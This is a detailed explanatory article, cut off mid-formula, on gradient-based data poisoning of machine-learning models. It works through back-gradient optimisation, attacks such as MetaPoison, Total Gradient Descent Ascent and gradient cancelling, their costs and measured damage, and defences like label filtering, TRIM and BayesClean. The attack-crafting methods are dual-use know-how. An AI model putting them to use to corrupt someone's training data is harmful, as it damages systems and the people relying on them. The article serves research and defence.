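The pseudocode also evaluates the Hessian and the mixed derivative at the parameters after each step, whereas Domke evaluates them at the parameters before it. With both approximations, the outer gradient after three steps is 0.263 instead of 0.306. Longer training makes the recovered starting value much less accurate but the gradient more accurate.

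| Training steps | Starting value recovered (true value 1) | Outer gradient, 2017 pseudocode | Outer gradient, stored parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.885 | 0.263 | 0.306 |
| 10 | 0.665 | 0.559 | 0.638 |
| 20 | 0.442 | 0.520 | 0.546 |
| 50 | 0.130 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

After 50 steps, the reversal recovers a badly wrong starting value of 0.13, but the gradient is still correct to three decimal places. This is because `dw` has shrunk almost to zero by the time the backward pass reaches the early steps, so errors there barely affect the gradient. At 10 and 20 steps, the pseudocode's result is closer to 0.5 than the exact result is, but only because the pseudocode happens to underestimate the overshoot. In a deep network, `dw` may not shrink like this, so reversal errors may not be harmless there.

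Smaller steps also make the reversal more accurate. With a step size of 0.01 and 30 steps, it recovers a starting value of 0.988. The program can also improve its first guess of 0.6144 by computing the slope there and using it to undo the step again, which gives 0.6349. Repeating this gives 0.6390, and so on towards 0.64. Each repetition requires one more gradient calculation.

Muñoz-González and colleagues say that gradient descent with a fixed step size can be traced backwards exactly, while Engstrom and colleagues call even this simple method non-reversible. Which is right depends on the step size. With a step of 0.1, every value of $w$ in the example comes from exactly one earlier value, so an exact reversal exists, although the 2017 pseudocode does not compute it. With a step of 0.5, one step takes every starting value to 0, so no calculation can recover the original value.

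The 2017 results don't depend on the reversal being exact, because Muñoz-González and colleagues measured the damage by training models on the finished poisoning points and testing them. A poor gradient would weaken the attack but could not exaggerate the measured damage.

### Momentum, and the digits it loses

Maclaurin and colleagues reversed a different training method, gradient descent with momentum. It gives the parameters a velocity, which builds up when successive slopes point the same way. The clearest statement of the rule is in the slides of a talk, Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams, *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization with Reversible Learning*:

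$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha v_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = \beta v_t - \nabla_w \mathcal{L}(w_{t+1})$$

Here $v$ is the velocity, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old velocity survives each step. The rule moves the parameters first and then computes the slope at the new position. Going backwards, the program already has that position, so it can compute the same slope, recover the old velocity and then undo the move:

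$$v_t = \frac{v_{t+1} + \nabla_w \mathcal{L}(w_{t+1})}{\beta}, \qquad w_t = w_{t+1} - \alpha v_t$$

For example, suppose $w = 1$, the velocity is −2, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.5$. The step moves $w$ to 0.8, where the slope is 1.6, so the new velocity is $-1 - 1.6 = -2.6$. The step can be reversed directly, without refining a guess. The slope at 0.8 is again 1.6, so the old velocity is $(-2.6 + 1.6)/0.5 = -2$ and the old parameter is $0.8 + 0.2 = 1$.

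The blog post *Reversible optimisers* compares this with a building block of neural networks designed to run backwards. The block splits its data into two halves and changes each half by an amount that depends only on the other, so subtracting the same amount undoes the change. With momentum, the two halves are the parameters and the velocity. If $\beta$ is 0, the rule becomes plain gradient descent, and the reverse formula would divide by zero because the update keeps none of the old velocity.

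Reversing training this way assumes exact arithmetic, but computers keep a limited number of digits. Maclaurin and colleagues report that simple reversal "fails utterly" as a result. Each multiplication by $\beta$ shrinks the velocity, and its last digits are lost. The reverse pass divides by $\beta$ at every step, which enlarges the error. With $\beta = 0.9$, dividing 100 times multiplies an error by nearly 38,000. Their reversed training ended far from the original starting point and usually produced numbers too large for the computer to represent.

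Storing more digits only postpones this, because training is meant to reach the same parameters from different starting values. In the example, 50 steps of plain gradient descent turn starting values of 1 and 1.1 into about 0.000014 and 0.000016. A computer that keeps four decimal places would store both as zero, so the starting value could not be recovered. Maclaurin and colleagues compare $\beta$ to friction. With $\beta = 1$ there is no friction and the motion is perfectly reversible, but the parameters never settle at an optimum.

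Physical simulations without friction are easier to reverse than training. *An Exact Bitwise Reversible Integrator* (Stam, 2022) combines two ways of storing numbers so that a simulation run backwards retraces its path to the last bit. The simulation's equations lose no information, so the method only had to fix the rounding. Training does have friction, so reversing it also requires the program to store the information that friction removes.

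Maclaurin and colleagues found a way to store very little of it. They represent each velocity as a whole number and $\beta$ as a fraction. If the velocity is 1,234,567 and $\beta$ is 9/10, dividing by 10 gives 123,456 with remainder 7, and multiplying by 9 gives 1,111,104. Ordinary arithmetic would lose the remainder, and the obvious remedy is to save it separately.

But the program can store the remainder, 7, in the velocity itself. The new velocity is a multiple of 9, so the program can add any number from 0 to 8 and still recover both parts later. Adding 7 gives 1,111,111. To reverse the step, the program divides by 9, which gives 123,456 with remainder 7, then multiplies by 10 and adds the 7, which restores 1,234,567. The addition changes only the last digits of a large number, so it has almost no effect on training. If the remainder is 9, it doesn't fit, and the separate store has to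 grow a little.

When $\beta$ is 0.9, the store grows by an average of about 0.15 bits per parameter per step. Saving the parameter itself would take 32 bits, so the method cuts memory use by a factor of about 200. With $\beta = 0.98$, the factor is about 1,000. An example in the slides is a training run with ten million parameters and 100,000 steps. Its full history would take four terabytes at 32 bits per number, or 20 gigabytes with a 200-fold saving. Maclaurin and colleagues say the whole calculation takes about twice as long as ordinary training.

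The 2017 attack used neither momentum nor this store of lost digits, so it lacked the exactness of the 2015 method. Later work on large networks has mostly avoided reversing training. Franceschi and colleagues showed that the backward pass works without reversible training if the program stores the training history. Engstrom and colleagues cite numerical precision as a reason to avoid reversal. They save some training states and recompute the others by running training forwards again.

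## Crafting poisoned points for small models and checking them

The outer gradient only shows which way to move a poisoned point. Muñoz-González and colleagues measured the harm done by the finished points by training small models on them, and in some experiments they compared it with the harm done by points that only had wrong labels.

### From a copied example to a poisoned point

The attacker copies a training point, gives the copy a wrong label and adds it to the training data. The attacker then uses the gradient steps to change the copy's features, working on one poisoned point at a time.

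The one-parameter example from the previous sections works the same way. Its clean point has input 1 and label 1. Adding a copy with the label flipped to −1 raises the validation loss from 0 to 0.5 before any optimisation. Moving the copy's input along the gradient to $x = 2.41$ raises the loss to 0.73. Over two-thirds of the damage therefore comes from the wrong label, but anyone who skipped the comparison would attribute all of it to the gradient.

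The attacker also has to choose $T$, the number of training steps to differentiate through. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, warn that a small $T$ can give a poor gradient, while a large $T$ can overfit the poisoned points to the validation data. In their experiments, the victim trains for exactly as many steps as the attacker assumed. This suits a worst-case test but does not show how well the points work on a victim who trains for longer.

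### Spam, ransomware and digits

The spam data were 4,601 emails, each described by 54 zeros and ones recording which words it contains. The malware data were 530 samples of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files, and 549 harmless programs. Each program was described by 400 zeros and ones recording whether it took actions such as changing the file system. Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked two linear classifiers, logistic regression and Adaline, and a neural network with one hidden layer of ten units. They trained on 100 examples, used 400 for validation and tested on the rest, and averaged the results over ten random splits.

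The digit experiments used logistic regression with 1,000 training images. One attack aimed to cause errors of any kind, and another to make the model classify 8s as 3s.

| Task | Model | Poisoned points | $T$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Logistic regression | Up to 20 | 100 | Error reaches about 30% |
| Spam | Adaline | Up to 20 | 80 | Error reaches about 30% |
| Spam | Small network | Up to 20 | 200 | Error reaches about 25% |
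| Digits, any error | Logistic regression | Up to 60 | 60 | Error nearly doubles |
| Digits, 8s read as 3s | Logistic regression | Up to 40 | 60 | Error on 8s rises from about 20% to 50% |

The spam figures are for an attacker who controls about 15% of the training data. The ransomware results were similar, except that the small network was as vulnerable as the linear models. The digit attacks needed less poison, under 6% of the training data for the general attack and under 4% for the attack on 8s. The general attack raised the error on every digit, although 5s were easier to poison than most. The attack on 8s also raised the error on 3s slightly and left the other digits almost unaffected.

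Muñoz-González and colleagues found the general digit attack much more effective than random label flips. They report no such comparison for spam or ransomware, so those results do not separate the effect of the gradient from that of the wrong labels. In the spam attack, a gradient step can also leave a crafted email with 0.4 of a word, and the paper does not mention rounding the finished points to zeros and ones. If the points kept fractional values, the spam figures overstate what an attacker sending real emails could achieve.

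Points crafted on one linear model harmed the other about as much. They harmed the small network less, but still noticeably. Points crafted on the network did far less damage to the linear models. In these tests, an attacker who didn't know the victim's model would therefore have done better to craft the points on a simple model.

### The convolutional network

The 2017 paper has "poisoning of deep learning algorithms" in its title, but the evidence for that is one small experiment. Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked a convolutional network, a type designed for images, with more than 450,000 parameters. It was trained on 1,000 images to tell apart the digits 1, 5 and 6. They added ten poisoned images, adjusted each twice, and repeated the experiment on five splits of the data.

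The network's error rose slightly, but not significantly. Random label flips had no substantial effect either. In the same setting, ten crafted points raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%, while ten random flips raised it only to 2.1%. Since 1% poison was enough to harm a linear model, the small amount alone does not explain why the network's error barely changed.

The images crafted for the network looked identical to the originals, while those for logistic regression had visible changes. Muñoz-González and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the shape of the network's decision function, as with the invisible changes that fool a trained network at test time. But the poisoned images did almost no harm to the network. The network may resist this kind of poisoning, or the gradient may have given poor directions and left the images close to where they started. It is unclear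 from this experiment which explanation is right. Later attacks with other approximations succeeded on deep networks, so the result is weak evidence that deep networks are safe.

Neither set of images transferred. Those crafted on logistic regression had no effect on the convolutional network, and those crafted on the network affected logistic regression about as much as random flips did.

### An independent rerun

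*Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger, 2021) repeated the attack on seven small datasets, using a network with ten hidden units and poisoning 10% of the training data. Average accuracy was 96% with clean data, 90% with random label flips and 88% with the back-gradient attack.

On spam, the flips alone raised the error from 12% to 18%, and the gradient raised it further to 21%. On four of the seven datasets, the two attacks gave the same accuracy to the nearest percentage point. The gradient had a clearer effect on the loss, which averaged 0.16 on clean data, 0.32 with flips and 0.42 with the full attack. This makes sense because the attack maximises the loss, which can rise without many more mistakes if the model becomes more confident in the ones it makes. For an auditor who cares about accuracy, flipping labels at random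 is a first test that takes little compute and may do nearly as much damage as the optimised attack.

Müller and colleagues also report that convolutional networks were more resilient. On four image tasks, a convolutional network averaged 94% accuracy under attack, compared with about 90% for the simpler network. But it did slightly worse than the simpler network on one of the four, and they do not report its accuracy without poison.

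Their defence detects poison by its wrong labels. They train a model on the poisoned data, then compute the probability it assigns to each training example's own label. Sorting the examples by this probability usually shows a steep rise, and they discard everything below it, retrain and repeat. This raised average accuracy from 89% to 94%. The poisoned points it missed made up 2.2% of the whole training set, or about a fifth of the poison. On clean data, the filter removed about 2% of the examples and reduced accuracy by almost nothing. It needs a large majority of the labels to be correct, and it does little against correctly labelled poison.

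### A cheaper attack on linear models

In *The Hammer and the Nut* (2021), Cinà, Biggio and colleagues asked whether an attack on a linear classifier needs the two-level calculation. Their alternative, BetaPoisoning, never trains the victim's model. To attack a classifier that separates 4s from 0s, it could put images labelled 0 where the 4s are most densely packed, so that no straight boundary can separate the two classes.

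The method estimates the density of one class from a sample and moves the poisoned point towards the densest part. It also builds each poisoned image as a weighted sum of real images. For the digits, 15 real images were enough, so the attacker adjusted 15 weights instead of 784 pixels.

Cinà and colleagues tested this on pairs of digits and pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, with a fifth of the training data poisoned. The damage was comparable to that from two-level attacks, and sometimes greater when the victim used only a weak penalty on large parameters. The heuristic crafted 100 digits in about 11 seconds, while the two-level attacks took 2 to 8 minutes. For 75 colour images, the heuristic took less than 10 seconds, while the two-level attacks took from 40 seconds to nearly five hours.

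The competing methods in these timings were the 2012 attack on support vector machines and a similar one on logistic regression, both of which use implicit differentiation. The timings don't cover the 2017 attack, which could be faster because back-gradient optimisation needs only a short training run for each gradient. Even so, the comparison makes it hard to justify a two-level attack on a linear classifier if the only aim is to lower accuracy with mislabelled points.

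One weakness of the heuristic is that it produces points that are easy to recognise. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (Gulciftci and Gursoy, 2025) found that the points bunch together near the average of the class they are placed among. One of the paper's defences flags any example whose average distance to its nearest neighbours is unusually small. On both digits and CIFAR-10, it caught every poisoned point and flagged no genuine ones. However, Gulciftci and Gursoy designed it after studying this particular attack, and an attacker who knew of it could spread the points out.

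BetaPoisoning's other weakness is that it needs wrong labels, so a data owner who publishes correctly labelled photographs can't use it. It also can't spread small changes over a whole dataset. The two-level problem covers the data owner's case because the poisoner can change the permitted set $\Phi$ and keep the same objective.

### A penalty that adapts to the attack

Earlier attacks held the victim's penalty on large parameters at a fixed strength, usually one chosen on clean data. A trainer who tunes the penalty after the attack may choose a different strength, which can limit the damage.

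In the one-parameter example, suppose the trainer adds $\tfrac{1}{2}sw^2$ to the training loss, where $s$ is the strength of the penalty. With the poisoned point included, training now ends at

$$\hat{w} = \frac{1-x}{1+x^2+s}$$

A larger $s$ pulls $\hat{w}$ towards zero. The table shows the validation loss with no poison and with the most damaging choice of $x$ for each strength.

| Penalty strength $s$ | Loss without poison | Loss under the worst attack |
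|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| 9 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Tuned on the clean validation point | 0 | 0.50 |

A fixed penalty gives some protection but does harm when there is no attack. A tuned penalty avoids this harm because the trainer sets $s$ to 0 when there is no poison. Under attack, the trainer makes $s$ very large, which holds $\hat{w}$ close to zero and limits the loss to 0.5.

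Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found the same pattern in their 2023 experiments. They trained logistic regression on 5,000 images from pairs of classes, such as 0s and 8s, and replaced up to 35% of them with poison. To keep this manageable, they optimised 350 poisoned images at once. Their attacker knew the trainer's validation data and how the trainer tuned the penalty.

With no penalty, or one tuned on clean data, the test error rose steeply. A very strong fixed penalty kept the rise moderate but made the model less accurate when there was no attack, especially on CIFAR-10. When the trainer tuned the penalty on trusted data, the model did about as well as an unpenalised one on clean data and a heavily penalised one under strong attack. The tuned penalty grew stronger with the amount of poison and then levelled off. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues conclude that the 2015 study of feature selection,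 which kept the penalty fixed, was too pessimistic about ridge regression and LASSO.

Their remedy needs validation data that the attacker cannot alter. Ordinary cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the training data and tests on the part held back, would tune the penalty on poisoned examples. A larger trusted set isn't always better, because in the worst case the attacker knows it too, and more validation data makes the poisoned points carry over better to new inputs. Whether the attacker or the defender gained more depended on the dataset.

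Similar attacks on networks with about 25,000 and 199,000 parameters affected the later layers more than the earlier ones. Giving each layer its own penalty could reduce the damage.

### Catching the points as outliers

In the one-parameter example, the most damaging point has an input of 2.41, far from the clean input of 1. A trainer who rejects inputs above 1.2 would remove it, but would miss a copy of the clean point with the wrong label, because its input is also 1.

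Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) argued in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* that outlier detection can counter the attacks on linear classifiers that predate the 2017 back-gradient attack. These attacks keep each feature within its permitted range but don't require the whole point to resemble real data, so the most damaging points lie far from genuine examples. Paudice and colleagues split a small set of trusted data by class and scored each new example by its distance from its labelled class. Removing the high-scoring examples greatly reduced the damage.

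Label flips did less damage than the optimal attacks without the filter but more with it, because they were much harder to detect. An attack is optimal only for the training process the attacker assumed, and many real systems clean their data first.

Müller and colleagues tested two versions of this filter against back-gradient points and got weaker results. Each version missed about a third of the poison and discarded genuine examples amounting to about 4 to 5% of the training set. But Müller and colleagues gave the filters no trusted data, which the original method relies on, and attacked a small neural network instead of a linear model, so their results do not contradict the 2018 finding.

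An attacker who expects a filter can also choose a poisoned point within its limits. If the filter in the example caps the input at 1.2, the most damaging point it allows still gives a loss of 0.585, compared with 0.73 without the filter and 0.5 from a flipped label alone.

### Trading damage for stealth

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues built this trade-off into the attack itself in their 2026 study of regression, where models predict numbers. The attacker maximises

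$$\alpha\,L(D_{\text{val}}, \hat{w}) - (1-\alpha)\,R(D_c')$$

Here $R$ is the risk of detection, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the attacker cares about damage. At $\alpha = 1$ the attacker ignores detection, and at $\alpha = 0.1$ stealth matters most.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues measure risk by how far a poisoned point lies from the clean model's prediction. For a single point, the risk is zero at one standard deviation of the clean data's errors. A point exactly on the prediction has a small risk, which keeps points from settling where they would do no damage. The risk is 9 times that small value at two standard deviations and 64 times at three. Damage and risk have different units, so they also rescale them. Without rescaling, a small change in $\alpha$ made the points jump from far outside the clean data to deep inside it.

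The experiments covered loan interest rates, heart disease, house prices and the energy use of appliances, with up to 45% of the training data poisoned. Most studies assume far less, but Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that this much is realistic for sensor data, because many devices come from the same supplier and share a weakness. The attacker knew the data and the model but not the defence.

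One of the defences, TRIM, fits a model, keeps the examples with the smallest errors, and repeats. A version of the parcel example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose eight genuine parcels took 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 4 days, an average of 2. The attacker adds four false records. The trainer knows there are four, so discards the four records that fit worst.

- If the false records are all 10 days, the average rises to 4.67. The false records fit worst, so the trainer discards all four and recovers the correct average of 2.
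- If they are all 3.5 days, the average rises to only 2.5. The genuine parcels that took 0, 1 and 4 days now fit worse than the false records. The trainer discards these three and one false record, and the average becomes 2.69. Repeating the process changes nothing.

In the second case the defence leaves the model further from the truth than no defence would. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues saw this when they tested defences including TRIM, Huber regression, which limits the influence of large errors, and SEVER, which removes examples with unusual gradients. At $\alpha = 0.1$, most of the defences raised the error above that of an unprotected model. Against the most aggressive attacks, some helped only when the share of poison was low, for example below 15%. The stealthy attacks did less damage to an unprotected model than the aggressive ones, so stealth helps the attacker only when the victim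 uses a filter.

The test put some of these defences at a disadvantage. Several need to be given the proportion of examples to remove, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set this to 40% throughout. If only 10% of the data are poisoned, at least three-quarters of the examples removed are genuine, so some of the harm may come from this setting. The setting can't explain all of the harm, because in a simulated example TRIM began to miss poisoned points when about 24% of the data were poisoned, even when it was given the correct number to remove.

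Their own defence, BayesClean, does not need that number or any trusted data. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives each prediction a range of uncertainty as well as a value. Poison that conflicts with the clean data widens this range, so genuine examples are less likely to fall outside it. BayesClean keeps the examples within a set distance of the prediction. In the experiments this limit was half a standard deviation, which is tight enough to remove many genuine examples too.

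BayesClean was about as good as the other defences when there was little poison and the attack was aggressive. Above roughly 20 to 30% poison, it did better than most of them, including against stealthy attacks. DUTI, a defence that uses a small trusted dataset, also did well except on house prices. BayesClean mostly kept its advantage on small neural networks, but the defences more often made these networks perform worse than they did with no defence.

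## Making the gradient affordable for deep networks

The 2017 attack becomes very slow on larger problems. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) reports a test of its published code on all of MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, with added poisoned images equal to 3% of the training set. Against a convolutional network, the attack took 2,153 hours, or about 90 days, and lowered accuracy by 0.09 percentage points.

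Researchers have since found several ways to make the calculation cheaper, and each has its own kind of error.

| Approach | What each update of the poisoned data requires | Source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | A few training steps on one or more models | Misses effects that take longer to build up |
| Approximate implicit gradient | A rough solution to one system of equations | Training has not reached an optimum, and the solution is inexact |
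| Gradient alignment or cancelling | Gradients at one fixed model, with no retraining | Real training may lead to a different model |
| Exact gradient with recomputed states | Several full training runs | The gradient is exact but may hold only for tiny changes |

### Differentiating through a few steps

Truncation means differentiating through only some of the training steps. In the one-parameter example, where the full gradient near the optimum is 0.5, the last two steps give 0.18, the last ten give 0.45 and the last 20 give 0.49. *MetaPoison*, a 2020 attack described below, cites a proof in *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* (2018) that the error shrinks exponentially as more steps are included. The proof uses results for training losses that curve upwards in every direction, and the losses of deep networks do not.

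Exponential shrinking can still be slow where the training loss is nearly flat. Suppose the model has a second parameter, along which the loss is 100 times flatter, with a curvature of 0.02 instead of 2. With a step size of 0.1, each training step moves the first parameter a fifth of the remaining distance to its optimum, but the second only a five-hundredth. Suppose also that moving a pixel harms the model through the first parameter with a strength of 10, and helps it through the second with a strength of 1. The implicit formula divides each strength by the corresponding curvature, so the full effect on the validation loss is 10/2 − 1/0.02 = −45. The last 20 steps alone give about +3, so an attacker using the truncated gradient would move the pixel in the wrong direction.

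A similar bias appears when researchers train for a few steps and then optimise the loss at that point. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) studied it in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, where they tuned step sizes. A small step size reduces random fluctuations in training and so lowers the loss quickly, but it also slows progress along flat directions that would lower the loss later. When they tuned over 100 steps, the resulting step sizes were too small by several orders of magnitude.

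Removing the bias does not always help much. *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2021) shortened training enough to differentiate through all of it. This gave clearly better models on three small datasets but about the same results on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. The paper speculates that tuning on this harder problem gets stuck in similar local optima either way. Both studies tuned training settings rather than data, so they don't show how much short horizons weaken a poisoning attack.

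*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) differentiated through only two training steps. Its attack was targeted and could, for example, make a model label one particular photograph of a bird as a dog. The poisoned images kept their correct labels. The attack could shift their colours slightly and also change each pixel by at most 8 out of 255.

Huang and colleagues found that points crafted on a single network overfitted to that network at that stage of training, and failed on newly initialised ones. They therefore used 24 surrogate models at different stages of training:

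1. Copy each surrogate and train the copy for two steps with the poisoned images in its data.
2. Measure how far each copy is from giving the target image the wrong label, and average over the 24 copies.
3. Differentiate this average with respect to the pixels, and adjust the poisoned images.
4. Train each surrogate for one more pass through the data. Restart any that have reached the end of training from new random parameters.

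They repeated this 60 times. Crafting 500 poisoned images took about six hours of GPU time.

Huang and colleagues argue that a short horizon has advantages of its own. Numerical errors build up during a long backward pass, and an exact gradient describes only one training run, whereas the victim's run will start from different parameters and use the data in a different order. Averaging over the 24 surrogates covers the poison's immediate effect at each stage of training but misses effects that take hundreds of steps to build up. The attack also worked on models trained by Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose internal workings were hidden from the attackers.

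It is less effective at causing general damage. When Lu and colleagues adapted it for this purpose in 2022, 3% poison lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, by 2.05 points on CIFAR-10.

### Approximating the implicit gradient

In 2022, Lu and colleagues proposed Total Gradient Descent Ascent, an attack that uses the implicit formula without first training the model to an optimum. It alternates between one update of the poison and 20 training steps for the victim's model. Each poison update evaluates the formula at the model's current parameters, using conjugate gradients and Hessian-vector products to avoid inverting the Hessian.

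The formula's error shrinks as the victim's model approaches its optimum, so the model has to keep training. When Lu and colleagues left the model fixed while crafting the poison, the damage to logistic regression fell from 2.79 points to 0.05.

They also trained a second network to turn a clean image and its label into a poisoned image with the same label, instead of adjusting each poisoned image separately. The outer gradient adjusts this network's parameters. The network can then produce thousands of poisoned images at once, so the running time doesn't grow with the amount of poison.

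The table compares the two attacks on MNIST with 3% poison.

| Victim | Back-gradient: accuracy lost, time | Total Gradient Descent Ascent: accuracy lost, time |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.53 points, 27 hours | 2.79 points, 1.1 hours |
| Three-layer network | 0.37 points, 239 hours | 1.50 points, 15 hours |
| Convolutional network | 0.09 points, 2,153 hours | 1.11 points, 75 hours |

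The new gradient may explain only part of the time saved, because the older code crafts poisoning points one at a time. On CIFAR-10, the new attack lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.95% to 89.41%, but took 162 hours on eight GPUs.

Lu and colleagues also found that the back-gradient attack does less damage on larger training sets, even when the proportion of poison stays the same. The 2017 digit experiments used 1,000 training images, so their results probably overstate what the attack would do to a full dataset.

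Conjugate gradients need a new Hessian-vector product in every round. In *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*, Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026) replaced these rounds with an approximate inverse computed directly using KFAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which treats each layer of the network separately. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries. KFAC instead stores two tables of a million entries each, one for how the layer's inputs vary together and one for how the loss gradients at its outputs vary together. Inverting these two tables gives an approximate inverse for the whole layer.

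KFAC leaves out interactions between layers and averages the two tables separately. For a layer with one weight, each training example's curvature is roughly its squared input times a factor that depends on the rest of the network. Suppose two examples have squared inputs of 1 and 9 and factors of 9 and 1. The average curvature is (1 × 9 + 9 × 1)/2 = 9, but KFAC multiplies the two averages and gets 5 × 5 = 25. If both factors were 4, KFAC would give the correct value, 20.

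Liao and colleagues measured the error on linear regression with 100 training examples and 500 parameters. It was under 1% for KFAC, about 8% for ten rounds of conjugate gradients, and 49% when the curvature was ignored. This test favours KFAC because, in linear regression with squared errors, the factor is the same for every example, so averaging separately loses nothing.

The poisoning results are better evidence. Liao and colleagues added KFAC to Total Gradient Descent Ascent, again with 3% poison. On MNIST, damage to a small network rose from 1.48 to 3.99 points, and crafting time fell from 7.3 to 3.2 hours. On CIFAR-10, damage to a convolutional network rose from 2.04 to 3.44 points, and crafting time fell from 21.5 to 6.2 hours. That network was much weaker than ResNet-18, with only 64% accuracy on clean data.

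### Matching or cancelling gradients

Gradient alignment needs neither retraining nor an inverse. The attacker takes a trained model and works out which way its parameters would have to move to achieve the attacker's goal. The attacker then adjusts the poisoned images until their training gradient points in the same direction. When the victim trains on them, each ordinary training step also moves the model towards that goal. The attack minimises

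$$1 - \frac{g_{\text{goal}} \cdot g_{\text{poison}}}{\lVert g_{\text{goal}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{poison}}\rVert}$$

Here $g_{\text{goal}}$ is the gradient of the attacker's loss and $g_{\text{poison}}$ is the training gradient from the poisoned images, both with respect to the model's parameters. The value is 0 if the two gradients point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths. If the goal's gradient is (3, 4), poison gradients of (30, 40) and (0.3, 0.4) both give 0, although the second may be too small to matter among clean data.

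*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, 2020) used alignment for targeted poisoning. The attack kept the labels correct and made almost invisible changes to a small fraction of the images. It was the first to cause targeted errors in modern deep networks trained from scratch on the full ImageNet collection of photographs. Fowl and colleagues later used alignment to protect whole datasets.

Gradient cancelling starts by choosing a bad model. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, then look for poisoned data that would make training stop at that model. The training slope there has to be zero:

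$$g_{\text{clean}}(w_{\text{bad}}) + \varepsilon\, g_{\text{poison}}(w_{\text{bad}}) = 0$$

The two terms are the average training gradients of the clean and the poisoned points, and $\varepsilon$ is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones. The attack adjusts the poisoned images to bring the sum as close to zero as possible. Since $w_{\text{bad}}$ stays fixed, the attack requires no retraining.

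In the one-parameter example, suppose the attacker wants training to end at $w = 0$. The clean point's slope there is −1, and the slope of a poisoned point with input $x$ is $x$, so the poisoned point from the earlier calculations, $x = 1$, cancels it. If the attacker wants $w = -0.5$ instead, the clean point's slope is −1.5. A poisoned point's slope is then $x - 0.5x^2$, which is at most 0.5, so the attacker needs three poisoned points, all at $x = 1$.

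Lu and colleagues show that common classifiers have thresholds of this kind. They give a formula for the minimum amount of poison needed to produce a chosen model, and evaluating it requires no training. For neural networks the formula gives only a lower limit, and exceeding it may not be enough. Linear regression has no threshold if the attacker can choose any input and label, because one sufficiently extreme point can move the fit anywhere.

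Bad models can be found by changing a trained network's parameters directly, within a limit. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this gave a model 21.69 points less accurate than the original. Reaching that model through training would require at least 1.29 poisoned images for every clean one. With only 3% poison, training couldn't reach it, but the network's accuracy still fell by 13.73 points. In the same comparison, accuracy fell by 5.54 points with Total Gradient Descent Ascent and by 6.01 with alignment.

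The damage depends heavily on the choice of bad model. Halving every parameter of a logistic regression makes it less confident without changing its predictions, but also lowers the threshold. On MNIST, with 3% poison, this change raised the damage from 22.97 to 44.11 points.

However, the poisoned images in these attacks could have pixel values outside the normal range, which an ordinary image file cannot store. When Lu and colleagues clipped the values on MNIST, the damage fell from 22.79 to 11.28 points for logistic regression and from 9.55 to 5.87 points for a convolutional network. The clipped figures are the relevant ones for a data owner or auditor, who works with ordinary image files.

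### Recomputing training instead of storing it

Engstrom and colleagues kept the exact gradient and reduced the memory needed to compute it. Their method, REPLAY, saves a few training states and recomputes the others by rerunning parts of training. Unlike reversible training, it never has to undo a step. But each rerun must exactly match the original, so the data order and all other random choices have to stay fixed.

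Suppose training takes 1,024 steps. The program first trains to the end, saving the states at the start and at step 512. The backward pass needs the last states first, so the program restarts from step 512 and saves the state at step 768. It then restarts from there, saves the state at step 896, and keeps halving the remaining steps until it has two neighbouring states. Once the backward pass has used them, the program deletes them and recomputes the preceding pair.

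Halving a run of 1,024 training steps down to single steps takes ten levels. Over the whole backward pass, the reruns at each level add up to one full training run, so the program runs training about 11 times in all. It stores at most two states per level, or about 20 instead of 1,024. For a model with one gigabyte of parameters, this reduces parameter storage from about a terabyte to 20 gigabytes.

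Splitting training into $k$ segments at each level requires about $k\log_k T$ states and $1+\log_k T$ training runs, where $T$ is the number of steps. For 1,024 steps, this gives:

| Segments at each level | States stored | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 11 |
| 4 | 20 | 6 |
| 32 | 64 | 3 |

By this count, four segments need the same storage as two and about half as much computation. Engstrom and colleagues used the method on models with up to two billion parameters.

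### When an exact gradient is no help

On standard training routines, REPLAY often returned infinite values or gradients that were useless for optimisation. Maclaurin and colleagues had seen similar behaviour in 2015 with a small network and large step sizes. If small changes to the training data change the trained model erratically, even a correct gradient is valid only for changes too small to be useful.

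For example, suppose the validation loss depends on a pixel value $x$ as $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$. The loss rises steadily with $x$, apart from a tiny ripple. But its exact slope is $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, which varies between −9 and 11. The slope is negative at nearly half of all values of $x$, and there an attacker who moved $x$ far in the direction the slope indicates would reduce the loss instead of raising it.

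Engstrom and colleagues call a training routine metasmooth if the effect of changing its data varies gradually. To measure this, they train three models: one on the original data, one after a small random change to the data, and one after twice that change. Let $a_i$ be the change in parameter $i$ from the first model to the second, and $b_i$ the change from the second to the third. The score is

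$$\hat{S} = \sum_i \frac{|a_i+b_i|}{\sum_j |a_j+b_j|}\;\operatorname{sign}(a_i)\operatorname{sign}(b_i)$$

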